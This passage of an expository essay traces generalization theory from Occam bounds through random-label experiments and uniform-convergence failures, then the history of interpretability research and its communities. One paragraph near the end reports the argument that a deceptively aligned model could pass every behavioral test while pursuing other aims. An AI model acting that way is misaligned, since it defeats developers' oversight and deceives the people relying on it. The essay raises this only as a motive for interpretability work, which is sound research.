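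The rest of Webb (1996), *Further Experimental Evidence Against the Utility of Occam's Razor*, provides more direct evidence. Webb took trees from C4.5, a widely used tree-learning program, and added branches that did not change their performance on the training data. He chose the additions on the assumption that similar objects usually belong to the same class. The enlarged trees predicted new cases more accurately than the originals, on average, over a variety of common learning tasks. A study by Robert Holte was more favorable to simplicity. Very simple rules came within a few percentage points of the accuracy of complex trees on several data sets, though Webb notes that they never did better.

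Domingos lists other counterexamples in later lecture slides, including ensembles, which combine the predictions of many models, and support vector machines, which separate two categories of data by the widest possible margin. Abu-Mostafa also mentions support vector machines, as models that look complex but belong to a small class of models. So the same method can be evidence against preferring models that look simple and for preferring small classes of models.

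None of this contradicts the Occam bound, which limits how large a model's error can be but does not rank models by their actual error. Webb's enlarged trees would have weaker guarantees under an ordinary code for trees, yet they made fewer mistakes. Domingos also points out that changing the code can make preferred hypotheses shorter. He therefore objects to inferring that a model is probably more accurate because it has a tighter guarantee.

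Philosophers still debate how far learning theory justifies Occam's razor. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) reports that some researchers cite theorems of learning theory to justify it, starting with those of Blumer and colleagues, while others cite formal results against it. According to Sterkenburg and colleagues, the theory supports keeping the class of functions small, or accepting some training errors in return for a smaller class, because either choice makes the training error a better guide to the risk, but it does not support a general belief that simpler functions are closer to the truth. Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, defend the usefulness of the algorithms that Blumer's theorem covers, but agree that these algorithms do not justify that belief.

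Domingos proposed using knowledge of the subject to prevent overfitting, instead of a general preference for simplicity. For example, a school might require that better homework never lower a student's predicted result. This would exclude many functions, so it could support a better bound. Teachers might also find the remaining functions easier to accept.

### What people find easy to follow

If comprehensibility is a separate goal, researchers have to measure it separately. *In defense of epicycles* (Endress, 2022) argues that formal simplicity generally has little to do with what people find simple to learn and process, because people have to use the mental mechanisms that evolution gave them. The trials by Muggleton and colleagues give some idea of how formal simplicity and ease of understanding can differ in practice.

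In 2016 they tested students of cognitive science at the University of Osnabrück on four short programs in Prolog, a logic-programming language. All the students had taken a course in Prolog, and the analysis covered 78 of them. Each program defined a family relation under the meaningless name "p", and the students answered seven questions about it. Some saw familiar words such as "father" inside the program, while others saw meaningless labels. Each student saw two of the four programs with a helper definition, equivalent to "parent", which the other definitions could reuse.

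The table gives each program's length by Muggleton and colleagues' measure, which counts every occurrence of a relation name or a variable. The mean scores combine the averages they report for students who named the relation correctly and those who did not.

| Relation | Length without helper | Length with helper | Students who named it correctly | Mean score out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 18 | 21 | 28 | 5.7 |
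| Grandparent | 36 | 21 | 50 | 5.9 |
| Great-grandparent | 96 | 24 | 54 | 6.2 |
| Ancestor | 30 | 27 | 32 | 4.2 |

The program for "ancestor" was short but had the lowest scores. It is recursive, defining a person's ancestors as their parents and the ancestors of those parents, so a reader has to follow it through an unknown number of generations. The program for "great-grandparent" was by far the longest without the helper, because it listed all eight combinations of mothers and fathers, but it had the highest scores. Everyone saw the programs in the same order, with "ancestor" last, so practice and fatigue may have affected the comparison.

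Shortening a program helped only in some conditions. The helper cut the "great-grandparent" program to a quarter of its length. The clearest improvement was among students who saw meaningless labels and had to answer the questions before naming the relation, and even that evidence was weak (p = 0.09).

Familiar words made the programs easier to understand, even though replacing "father" with "q1" need not change the code length. Students who could name the relation also scored higher, by 2.67 questions for "ancestor". Muggleton and colleagues acknowledge that causation could run in either direction, since a student who has already worked out the answers may find the name more easily. Telling students to think of a name first did not improve their scores.

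Unlike code length, comprehension also varies with the reader. In a pilot with 16 computer science students at Imperial College London who had a stronger background in Prolog, 13 answered every question correctly.

The second trial tested Michie's ultra-strong criterion. Muggleton and colleagues disguised the grandparent relation as a problem in fictitious chemistry and asked 22 students to find the rule from examples. Only one succeeded. The other 21 averaged 1.76 out of 7 before seeing the rules that a learning program called Metagol had found, and 5.24 afterward. Another 21 students, who saw the rules without first trying to find them, averaged 4.33, so the improvement was probably not just the effect of taking the test twice. But the trial covered only one relation and students who already knew logic, so it can't show how well other people would understand other rules.

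Studies reviewed by Muggleton and colleagues suggest that layout matters too. Huysmans and colleagues found in 2011 that people answered more accurately, quickly and confidently with decision tables than with the other formats. Lakkaraju and colleagues compared ordered lists of rules, in which each rule applies only if all earlier ones have failed, with sets of rules that can be read independently. People were three times more accurate at describing a class from the independent rules, and their descriptions were shorter. Length does seem to matter sometimes. In one of two cases in a survey by Allahyari and Lavesson, people rated more complex models as harder to understand.

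### Messages called explanations

In one line of research, the short code and the readable model did coincide. Chris Wallace and David Boulton introduced the idea behind minimum message length in 1968, treating learning as the problem of sending data to someone else in as few bits as possible. The first part of the message is a hypothesis, and the second is the data, encoded on the assumption that the hypothesis is true. Wallace called this two-part message an "explanation" of the data. Jorma Rissanen developed a closely related principle, minimum description length, from 1978 onward.

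Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the homework averages of 1,000 students, and the sender wants to transmit who passed. Sending one bit per student would take 1,000 bits. Alternatively, the sender can transmit a threshold on the average, which takes about 7 bits, and then identify the students it misclassifies. If there are 60 exceptions, stating their number and identities takes about 333 bits, for a total of 340.

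The sender might instead use the 44-bit list of five rules, assuming both people have the data for its 200 conditions. With 55 exceptions, the message takes about 357 bits, so the extra rules add more bits than they save. With 50 exceptions, it takes about 336 bits, a small net saving. The principle thus balances complexity against errors without a separate penalty to tune.

Ross Quinlan and Ronald Rivest applied this idea to decision trees in 1989. Their code went through a tree node by node. One bit showed whether a node was a test or an endpoint, and further bits identified the attribute to test or the class to predict. The message then listed the exceptions to the tree's predictions. They looked for the tree that made the whole message shortest, which meant removing branches that took more bits to encode than they saved by correcting errors. A person could read the resulting tree, and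 its code length could also be used in an Occam bound, provided that the code was fixed beforehand.

But the trees were readable because Quinlan and Rivest had chosen a code for trees. Minimum message length works just as well with a code for network weights or encryption keys, and it doesn't penalize a hypothesis that people can't understand. Wallace also used "explanation" to mean an account of the data, whereas interpretability researchers want to explain the model. A description of a small decision tree can explain both, but when the first part of the message lists a million network weights, that list itself needs explaining.

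Competition on accuracy weakened the connection further. A random forest of a hundred trees takes roughly a hundred times as many bits to write down as one tree, but researchers who cared mainly about test error had little reason to give it up for a model with a shorter code. They could also measure its accuracy on held-out data, without a code-length bound.

Those who still wanted small trees could defend them on practical grounds. Webb wrote that simple hypotheses are generally easier to understand, communicate and use, though he denied that they should be expected to predict better. This was a reasonable assumption about many small trees, but counting bits took far less work than testing whether people understood a tree, and researchers could easily use size as a substitute for comprehension. By the time trials with people showed how imperfect this substitute was, much of machine learning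 had moved to neural networks, for which neither the raw code length nor the list of weights was much use.

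## What generalization theory could not explain about neural networks

The usual bounds give no guarantee for a network with a million weights and 10,000 training examples, yet such networks often predict well. Nagarajan traces this puzzle to work by Leo Breiman in 1995 and Peter Bartlett in 1998. An experiment in 2016 made it hard to defend one natural answer, which was that training reaches only a small part of what a network can express, so a bound for this smaller class would be useful.

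### Networks that memorize random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained standard image classifiers on two versions of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories such as cats, ships and trucks, with 50,000 images for training. One version had the original labels, and the other had a random label for each image. They used the same networks and training settings for both. Since random labels have no connection to the images, no network trained on them can be expected to get more than about 10% of new images right.

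The networks memorized the random labels almost perfectly. The table shows results without the usual methods for preventing overfitting. With the true labels, all four networks reached 100% training accuracy.

| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
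| AlexNet | 1.39 million | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| Plain network, one hidden layer | 1.21 million | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Memorizing random labels took only slightly longer than learning the true ones. The networks could also fit images made of random pixels. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million images in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels. When Zhang and colleagues randomized only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the network still fitted the whole training set, and its test error rose steadily toward 90% as they randomized more labels.

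Techniques for reducing overfitting did not explain the difference. Adding weight decay, which penalizes large weights, and random cropping of the images raised the small Inception network's test accuracy on true labels only from 85.75% to 89.05%. Weight decay stopped AlexNet from memorizing random labels, but it did not stop Inception or the plain networks.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer and only 2n + d weights can produce any labels for n examples, each described by d numbers. The construction projects the inputs onto a line where no two coincide. Each hidden unit has a threshold just below one of the inputs and outputs zero for any input below that threshold. The output weights can then be set in order along the line, because each new weight corrects one label without changing the earlier ones. For CIFAR-10, this takes about 103,000 weights, a sixteenth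 as many as in the small Inception network.

### What the experiment rules out

If a bound's complexity term depends only on the hypothesis class and the sample size, the term is the same for true and random labels. A bound that holds for every distribution must also cover images with random labels, where the generalization gap is about 90 percentage points, so the term must be at least that large. For the Inception network trained on true labels, the bound then allows an error rate of 90%, although the network's test error is about 14%. A more careful proof can't fix this, because the bound would still have to cover random labels.

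This argument applies to the VC dimension and to Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the best function in a class can match labels chosen by coin flips. Zhang and colleagues expect this complexity to be close to its maximum of 1 for these networks. The argument also applies to uniform stability, the largest effect that replacing one training example can have on an algorithm's predictions. This is a worst case over all data sets, so it doesn't depend on whether the labels are real.

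The idea that training reaches only a small class also has a problem. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that the training error would then have to be close to the risk. Networks trained on random labels would therefore make many training errors, but they made almost none.

The experiment does not rule out measures that use the training labels or the trained weights, because these do differ between the two runs.

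Sterkenburg and colleagues use the term "benign interpolation" for a model that fits its training data perfectly and still predicts well. This is especially hard to explain when some labels are wrong. If 10% of all yes-or-no labels are flipped at random, even the best possible rule has an expected error of 10% on new data. A model that fits every training label has no training error, so the gap between its training error and its expected error is at least 10 points. A valid bound on that gap therefore can't shrink to zero as the data grows, as classical bounds do. Sterkenburg and colleagues call such bounds vacuous, although a bound of 10 points is still informative when the noise is low.

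Test error can also fall as models grow beyond the size needed to fit the training data. In 2019, Mikhail Belkin and colleagues described a pattern called double descent, in which test error falls as the model grows, rises until the model can just fit the training set, and then falls again. Alicia Curth and colleagues later argued that a better way of counting parameters restores the classical U-shaped curve for several kinds of model, but they did not address deep networks.

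### Bounds that grow with more data

Theorists turned to properties of the trained weights. There was a precedent in support vector machines, whose generalization bounds can depend on the length of the weight vector instead of the number of weights. Nagarajan describes the plan as finding a quantity that training keeps small, then proving that networks generalize when that quantity is small.

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, list five things such a bound should do:

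- It should be small, ideally below 1.
- It should change with the network's width and depth as the actual gap does.
- It should apply to the network that training produced, not to a modified version.
- It should increase with the share of random labels.
- It should shrink with more data as fast as the actual gap.

No bound they knew of met even the first four together. To test the last, they trained five-layer networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, until the networks classified 99% of the training images correctly by a fixed margin. The test error fell roughly as n^(−0.43), where n is the number of training examples. But the weights moved farther from their starting values as n grew, and two prominent bounds that depend on quantities like this distance grew at least as fast as n^0.68. At these rates, ten times as much data would cut the test error by a factor of 2.7 and multiply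 the bounds by at least 4.8.

The networks in this experiment updated their weights after every example. The bounds behaved better when each update used a larger batch, so the failure depends partly on the training method. Still, even crude bounds based on the number of weights shrink as the training set grows.

### A classifier on which uniform convergence fails

Nagarajan and Kolter then tested uniform convergence under the most favorable conditions. They considered only the functions that the algorithm picks on typical samples from one distribution, rather than every function the network can express. These functions all have very low risk. If the bound is large even for this class, choosing a different class cannot help.

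Their main example is a linear classifier, which predicts a label y of +1 or −1 from the sign of a weighted sum. Each input has two parts:

signal = 2yu, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n

noise = D independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 32/D

The weights start at zero, and training adds each training input, multiplied by its label y, to them. The signal weights therefore become 2nu, and the noise weights become the sum of the training inputs' noise, each multiplied by its label.

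Suppose there are 1,000 training examples and a million noise dimensions. For a new input, the signal contributes 2nu · 2yu = 4y to the sum. The input's noise is unrelated to the noise in the training data, so it typically contributes about 1 in either direction. The classifier misclassifies only about 4 in 100,000 new inputs.

For a training input, the noise weights include that input's own noise, so the noise adds its squared length, about 32, in the direction of the correct label, and the sum is about 36y. If we reverse the sign of the noise in every training input and leave the signals and labels unchanged, the noise contributes about −32y, the sum is about −28y, and the classifier gets every altered example wrong.

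The altered sample, a mirror image of the original, is just as likely as the original because the normal distribution is symmetric. Uniform convergence fails because of this symmetry. A uniform convergence bound may exclude a small share of unrepresentative samples, but it must exclude the same ones for every function. At 95% confidence, it can exclude at most 5% of samples. The mirror images of those samples make up at most another 5%, so with at least 90% probability the bound includes both a sample and its mirror image. A classifier trained on such a sample has a risk near zero but an error of 100% on the mirror image, so the bound must allow a gap of almost 100 percentage points between the two.

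The result applies to VC, Rademacher and weight-norm bounds, no matter how the class of models is restricted. Nagarajan and Kolter extend it to PAC-Bayes bounds, which apply to a probability distribution over models and measure how far that distribution is from one chosen before seeing the data. The same reasoning covers the Occam bound, since Hoeffding's inequality limits errors in both directions. Describing a million arbitrary noise weights takes too many bits for that bound to be useful.

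Their proof doesn't cover one-sided bounds, which limit only how far the risk can exceed the training error, but they knew of no easy way to get such bounds from existing tools. The proof also leaves open whether uniform convergence would work when training includes explicit regularization such as weight decay.

The example is artificial, so it doesn't show that the same thing happens with photographs. But Nagarajan and Kolter found it in a network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to separate points on two spheres with the same center and slightly different radii. They moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label. The network misclassified all the moved points, even though its error on random new points was low and fell as the training set grew. They conjecture that large networks often learn a boundary that is simple overall but has tiny irregularities near the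 training data, which rarely affect new inputs but make uniform convergence fail.

### No bound can be tight everywhere

Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, consider any bound computed from the training sample and the learned function, whether or not it uses uniform convergence. They call a bound uniformly tight if it is close to the risk for every algorithm and distribution. They prove that no such bound exists when the sample size is at most half the VC dimension of the class. In that case, any estimate of the risk is off by at least about one eighth for at least 49% of algorithm-distribution pairs.

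The earlier example of predicting birthdays from student ID numbers gives the same figure. Suppose a program returns a function that fits everyone in its sample, which is half the college. In one college, the function is also right about everyone else, so its risk is zero. In another, it is right about only half of the others, so its risk is 25%. Both colleges have the same sample and function, so any estimate of the risk based on these is also the same. It must be wrong by at least 12.5 percentage points in one of the colleges.

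Knowing the algorithm can help in estimating the risk. If an algorithm ignores the data and always returns the same function, the training error is an excellent estimate of the risk. But Gastpar and colleagues prove that if an algorithm learns certain rich sets of functions well, no bound for it is tight for every distribution. One example uses parity functions, which depend on whether the number of 1s in selected positions of the input is even or odd. If an algorithm learns a suitable set of these functions, no estimate is reliably within 25 percentage points of its risk on every distribution.

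Uniform tightness is a demanding standard, and someone who classifies photographs may not care that a bound is loose for parity functions. A small bound is still a valid guarantee, but when a bound is large, the sample and the learned function may not show whether the risk is also large. Gastpar and colleagues therefore recommend bounds for specific combinations of algorithm and distribution. They also acknowledge that researchers disagree about which published bounds their theorem covers.

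Nagarajan and Kolter suggested algorithmic stability as an alternative to uniform convergence. In *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems*, Katende (2026) tracks how the effect of replacing one training example grows or shrinks during training. If the total effect stays small, the average generalization gap is small. But Katende sketches a proof that some models fit their training data perfectly and predict well even though replacing one example has a large effect, so stability can't explain every case either.

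### What would count as an explanation

A bound can be numerically tight, it can track how the generalization gap changes, and it can give a reason why the gap is small. Tightness matters most to someone who only wants to predict a network's error. Nagarajan considers tracking more important than tightness for explaining generalization. He thinks it is worse for a bound to miss the effect of sample size than to miss small effects of the training settings, though he admits that such judgments are partly subjective.

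Nagarajan's later work shows that an estimate can be accurate without explaining much. He trains two networks on the same task and measures how often they disagree on unlabeled images. This rate is close to their test error. He also offers a theory of why the two numbers match, but it doesn't explain why both are low. The method uses images that were not available in training, which led him to reconsider his rule that an explanation should use no more information than the learner had.

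A bound that tracks the generalization gap across many experiments doesn't necessarily explain it, because the bound's complexity measure might happen to change along with the real cause.

Sterkenburg and colleagues focus on the reason. The classical theorems link the gap to the simplicity of the function class. In many newer explanations, the class is complex but training selects a simple function from those that fit the data. These explanations hold only if training does favor simple functions and simple functions predict better than the others.

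Theorists can sometimes prove which solution training will find. In linear regression with more variables than examples, the standard training method finds the solution with the smallest weight vector. But Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem showing in general that such individual functions predict better. Zhang and colleagues had already described a case in which preprocessing the images gave a linear model larger weights and a lower test error. The classical theorems don't support a preference for small weights, although calling it "Occam's razor" suggests that they do.

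An assumption about the data could fill the gap. The world might be simple, or people might collect and organize data in ways that produce simple patterns. Sterkenburg and colleagues think the first idea is too sweeping to explain much. Researchers can also look for assumptions that hold in particular fields, which give less general explanations that are much easier to test. Batterman and Woodward argued in 2025 that natural images have distinctive statistical patterns that deep networks are well suited to find. Damien Teney and colleagues found that the bias toward simplicity in common networks suits images but not some other tasks, such as learning from tables.

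### Did the theory fail?

Some researchers think these results showed that the classical programme had failed. It sought a measure of complexity that would explain why networks work in practice, but its main measures could not distinguish learning from memorizing. These researchers think theorists need a new idea rather than refinements of the old bounds. Some of them have since become slightly more hopeful about mean-field theory, which uses methods from physics to study very wide networks.

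Wilson takes the opposite view, that "understanding deep learning does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did." He agrees that VC dimension and Rademacher complexity don't explain these results. But Occam and PAC-Bayes bounds can account for which functions an algorithm prefers, so they don't have to penalize a model for belonging to a large class. He calls such a preference a soft inductive bias.

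Wilson illustrates it with a polynomial that includes powers up to x¹⁵ and penalizes the coefficients of higher powers more heavily. If the data lie on a straight line, the penalty keeps those coefficients close to zero. If the data are more complicated, the model can use the higher powers. In his experiments, this model did as well as or better than both a quadratic and an unpenalized polynomial of degree 15, on three problems and at every sample size. A similar polynomial of degree 150 can fit pure noise perfectly and still give reasonable predictions on structured data, so benign interpolation is not unique to neural networks.

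The Occam bound can also distinguish the two networks in the random-label experiment. Fifty thousand random labels from ten categories take about 166,000 bits to write down. A function that reproduces them all almost certainly needs a description about that long, which makes the added term 1.07 and the bound vacuous, as it should be for a network that has only memorized its labels. If a network trained on the true labels could be compressed to 10,000 bits, its added term would be 0.26. Researchers have since obtained non-vacuous bounds for large networks by compressing them.

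Sterkenburg and colleagues object that such a bound is tight only if the functions that fit the data also have short descriptions in the chosen code. This depends on the data, so the explanation still relies on an assumption about the learning problem. They also suggest that Wilson's approach may be a version of the classical method of trading accuracy on the training data for simplicity.

Wilson is right that existing theorems can separate learning from memorizing, so the stronger claim that the old theory has nothing to offer is wrong. But his bound takes the size of the compressed network as an input. It doesn't explain why training on photographs produces a network that compresses well, which is a large part of what people wanted to know.

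### From the class to the trained network

Theorists can calculate the VC dimension of a class of networks without training one, but they can measure a network's compressed size, or how far its weights have moved, only after training it. Theorists who wanted to explain generalization therefore had to study particular trained networks, as interpretability researchers do. Zhang and colleagues had already connected the two subjects in 2016, when they wrote that a good account of what distinguishes networks that generalize would also help make networks more interpretable.

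The linear classifier shows how explaining a model's mechanism could help derive a generalization bound. Someone who knows how the data were generated can see from the classifier's weights that the signal weights determine nearly every prediction on new inputs. Deleting the million noise weights leaves a classifier with few parameters, low risk and a useful bound. But Nagarajan and Kolter point out that this bound applies only to the reduced classifier and doesn't fully explain why the original generalizes. Their theorem shows that, in this example, no uniform convergence argument can extend the guarantee to the original. Extending it would require other evidence, such as how often the two classifiers disagree on new inputs.

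## How interpretability became a field with its own questions and standards

Theorists studied classes of networks before they turned to particular trained ones. Other researchers had been examining trained networks since the 1980s to find out what each network had learned, decades before this work had a common name or its own conferences.

### Rules extracted from networks

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces interpretability to early studies of small networks. Geoffrey Hinton showed in 1986 that a network can learn to spread its representation of a concept across several units, and that people can recognize features in some of those units. In 1991 Jeffrey Elman analyzed a network that processed sentences one word at a time. He reduced its internal state to a few dimensions and tracked how it changed with each word.

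In the 1990s some researchers tried to turn networks into explicit rules. Lee Giles and colleagues (1992) trained recurrent networks, which process a sequence one symbol at a time, to decide whether strings of 0s and 1s obeyed a simple grammar. They divided the possible values of the internal state into regions, treated each region the network visited as a single state, and recorded which state each symbol led to. The result was a finite automaton, a diagram of states and transitions that a person can follow by hand. For the rule "the string contains an even number of 1s", the diagram needs only two states, because a 1 switches between them and a 0 changes nothing. Some of the extracted automata classified new strings more accurately than the networks they came from. An attempt to explain a network had therefore also produced a better predictor, although the true rules in these experiments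 were themselves small automata.

Other methods ignored the network's internal state. In 1996 Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik published Trepan, a program that used a trained network to label extra inputs and grew a decision tree to imitate those labels. Such a tree has to be scored on both its accuracy on the true labels and its agreement with the network, which researchers called fidelity. A tree that corrects one of the network's mistakes gains accuracy but loses fidelity. Valiant's definition of learning doesn't require one rule to imitate another, so it doesn't use fidelity.

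### Definitions and a dissent

By 2016, when Lipton first circulated his essay, many researchers described their models as interpretable, but few explained what they meant. Lipton argued that people want interpretability when a model's test score doesn't capture what they care about. An employer may want a hiring program to be productive, ethical and legal, but nobody knows how to write a function that measures ethics. Conditions may also change once a model is in use. Borrowers who learn how a credit model works can improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits, without changing how they spend, which can make the model less accurate.

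Learning theory could contribute to one of Lipton's categories, algorithmic transparency, which concerns the training procedure instead of the finished model. For a linear model, one can prove that training will reach a unique solution, even on new data sets. Nobody could offer such a guarantee for deep networks. Under Lipton's categories, a theorem about training would have counted as progress in interpretability, but few later researchers used the word this way.

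Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, gave a similar diagnosis and proposed three ways to evaluate explanations. The most convincing, which also takes the most effort, is to have real users do their real task. An easier option is to give people a simplified task, such as predicting a model's output from its explanation. The easiest uses no people and scores a formal property, such as the size of a decision tree. It is safe only when earlier trials have shown that the property tracks what people understand, the same problem that had already come up with code length.

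These papers did not settle the matter. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes both as responses to a lack of consensus and rigor in the field's definition, aims and practices. It also calls for better practice, because several popular methods had turned out to have technical flaws.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who builds readable models, objected to explaining black boxes at all when the stakes are high. Her 2019 article, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that a simpler surrogate matching the original model everywhere would make the original unnecessary. If the original is still needed, the surrogate must be wrong in some cases. A surrogate that agrees with the original on 90% of cases, for example, misdescribes the other 10%, and its users may not know which cases those are.

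Rudin also denied that readable models must be less accurate. A list of three rules about age, sex and prior offences predicted re-arrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. She argued that when many models fit the data almost equally well, a readable one is probably among them. Breiman had already used the fact that many models can fit almost equally well to cast doubt on conclusions drawn from any one of them.

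Rudin's case is strongest for tables whose columns have a clear meaning, such as age or number of arrests. A list of three rules is also short enough for the Occam bound to give a useful guarantee, so a researcher who followed her could have studied explanation and generalization together. But nobody had a short list of rules for recognizing photographs or continuing a text, so researchers who wanted to understand how machines did these tasks had to study the networks.

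### Two communities that study language models

Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, describe how two groups came to study interpretability separately. The older group worked in natural language processing (NLP), the part of AI concerned with human language. From about 2016 its members studied how networks represent grammar. They held the first BlackBoxNLP workshop in 2018, and in 2020 the main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) added an interpretability track.

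One of interpretability researchers' main tools was the probe, a small classifier that predicts some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's internal activity. Critics soon found that poorly designed probes could appear to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones, so a probe's accuracy meant little without a baseline. Some researchers also altered the internal activity to check whether the network used the information the probe had found.

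The other group began in computer vision. Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" while he and colleagues at OpenAI were publishing a series of articles about circuits between March 2020 and April 2021. He wanted to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, which then dominated interpretability for images and faced growing skepticism. Members of the team later moved to the AI company Anthropic and turned to language models. In 2021 they compared their work to recovering readable source code from a compiled program.

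This was a new approach in computer vision, but in NLP it continued work already under way. Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute the separation that followed mostly to culture. Many newcomers came from outside NLP, or outside machine learning, because they believed that language models threatened human survival and that understanding them could reduce the danger. A training program called MATS became a major route into the field. Until mid-2023, the newcomers shared most of their findings on blogs, on forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed publishing at all because they feared it would speed up the development of dangerous capabilities.

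Many NLP researchers didn't know that this community existed. When its members began submitting to academic conferences, NLP researchers complained that the submissions reinvented existing methods and ignored about five years of earlier work. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) gives the community's reply that detailed mechanistic explanations offered deeper insight than the older methods.

Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four meanings of "mechanistic":

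- **Narrow technical:** research that explains a network's output through causal steps among its internal representations.
- **Broad technical:** any research on a network's internals.
- **Narrow cultural:** any work from the community that grew up around Olah's programme and AI safety.
- **Broad cultural:** all interpretability research, especially on language models.

Induction heads, components of a language model that help it continue a repeated pattern, meet the narrow technical definition. After "ABABA", they locate an earlier "A" and raise the probability of "B", which followed it. Some researchers want a stricter definition that requires an account of the whole causal path from input to output. Induction heads alone would not meet it, because an account of them leaves out how the network recognizes that the text is a repeating pattern.

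The cultural meanings led to odd classifications. In a 2022 guide, Neel Nanda, a leading mechanistic researcher, classified activation patching as mechanistic. This technique copies internal values from one run of a network into another to see how the output changes. But he classified the paper he credited with the technique as non-mechanistic.

By 2024, many NLP researchers had adopted the label, which attracted students and grants. Barez and colleagues also describe scattered communities coming together under the label. *Unboxing the Black Box*, however, reports that academics had not broadly adopted it.

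### One network or a whole class

Unlike the two groups of language researchers, interpretability and generalization theory did not share methods, so their separation needs its own explanation. One possible reason is that they studied different objects. A VC bound applies to every function in a class, whereas a circuit belongs to one network.

This difference was large in the 1990s, but both fields have since narrowed it. After the random-label experiment, theorists looked for bounds that depend on the trained weights. Some interpretability researchers study how induction heads form during training. Others work on developmental interpretability, which grew out of the mechanistic community and uses singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how the geometry of the loss affects learning.

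A finding about one network can also apply to others. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that networks with different starting weights, architectures or training data often develop similar internal representations. How similar they appear depends heavily on the chosen measure, and researchers don't yet know how widely the pattern holds. Where it holds, a description of one network also describes part of what a training method tends to produce.

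Simon and colleagues observe that mechanistic interpretability researchers have mostly described what networks learned and put less effort into explaining why training produced it.

### Interventions and proofs

In much of the work, interpretability researchers alter parts of a network and observe the effect, while theorists prove theorems, but there are clear exceptions. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) is a formal analysis of the field that comes with experiment code and formalizations in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

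Theorists have moved toward experiments too. Simon and colleagues describe deep learning theory as changing from a mathematical study of what is possible into an empirical science. They prefer accurate predictions of average behavior to rigorous worst-case bounds and advise newcomers to include experiments in every paper.

A more lasting difference is what the evidence is about. *Trading places*, an article in The Transmitter on the exchange of methods between neuroscience and machine learning, reports the view that a causal mechanism is a predictive relationship that persists when an intervention removes misleading correlations. The basketball classifier's color rule would fail this test if someone dyed a ball brown.

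A bound on risk covers only the training distribution, whereas an intervention can test a case outside it or create an internal state that no ordinary input would produce. Researchers in the two fields collected different evidence partly because they wanted to know about different conditions. The Transmitter notes that interventions can also mislead researchers, sometimes by leading them to attribute a function to the wrong part of a network, and that simplified descriptions of a model's internal activity can fit the original data but fail on new data.

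### Meaning without a formula

Interpretability researchers also want descriptions in terms of human concepts, which are hard to define mathematically. Simon and colleagues invite readers to write a function that separates dogs from cats using only pixel values. They add that people invented deep learning because such problems are difficult.

Learning theorists let people label photographs and proved theorems about how often a program disagrees with the labels, so they never had to define a cat. Interpretability researchers can use a similar approach. If someone claims that part of a network responds to legal language, others can use that description to predict when that part will become active on new text. Researchers already score automatically generated descriptions by how accurate such predictions are. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) warn in *Causality is Key for Interpretability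 Claims to Generalise* that the scores can be high even for random structure, so a good score doesn't show that the description captures anything the network uses.

Joshi and colleagues define a feature as a subspace, a set of directions in the network's internal activity, without referring to meaning. They leave it to experiments to determine whether a feature corresponds to a concept. This suggests that the difficulty of formalizing meaning explains well why theorems about what a feature stands for are lacking. It explains less well why theorists neglected mechanisms, which they can describe without human concepts.

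### Venues, money and safety

The fields also had different institutions. Simon and colleagues name the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing as a center for statistical work on deep learning. Physicists who study learning meet at places like the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics and the Les Houches School of Physics. Mechanistic interpretability is strongly associated with Anthropic, AI safety and Effective Altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that charities connected to the movement have given millions of dollars in grants for mechanistic interpretability research. Academic laboratories increasingly do this research too.

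The two communities studying language models often used similar methods and still overlooked each other's work. Institutions can therefore divide researchers into separate fields even when they don't disagree about the subject. But these institutions can't have caused interpretability's original separation from generalization theory, because the mechanistic community formed after 2020, and Zhang and colleagues and Lipton were already writing for largely different debates in 2016.

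Concern about safety also influenced researchers' thinking. Barez and colleagues argue that tests of a model's behavior are not robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. Such a model might behave well in every test but badly in use. A bound on its average error under test conditions would offer little reassurance, but a reliable account of its internal workings might reveal the problem.

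Yet a concern for safety doesn't have to keep the fields apart. Simon and colleagues cite safety as one reason to seek a theory, because regulators need a clear description of what they regulate. Some people in the safety community also doubt the value of mechanistic interpretability, and Barez and colleagues say it is unclear whether current methods can handle the failures that behavioral tests miss.

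None of these reasons alone explains the whole history. The fields' different objects of study best explain their early separation, and the interest in changed conditions explains why it lasted after theorists began to study trained networks. Institutions probably kept the fields further apart than their different questions alone would have.

### How strong the evidence of separation is

Much of this history rests on testimony. Saphra and Wiegreffe use social media posts, guides and workshop records, and their own background is in the NLP community. They do cite one count, in which Saphra found that more than three times as many papers at ICML 2020, a leading machine learning conference, cited CVPR, the main computer vision conference, as cited any ACL conference. This is good evidence that machine learning researchers paid more attention to images than to language, but it doesn't measure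 how separate interpretability and generalization theory are. Counting how often papers in those two fields cite each other would test that more directly.

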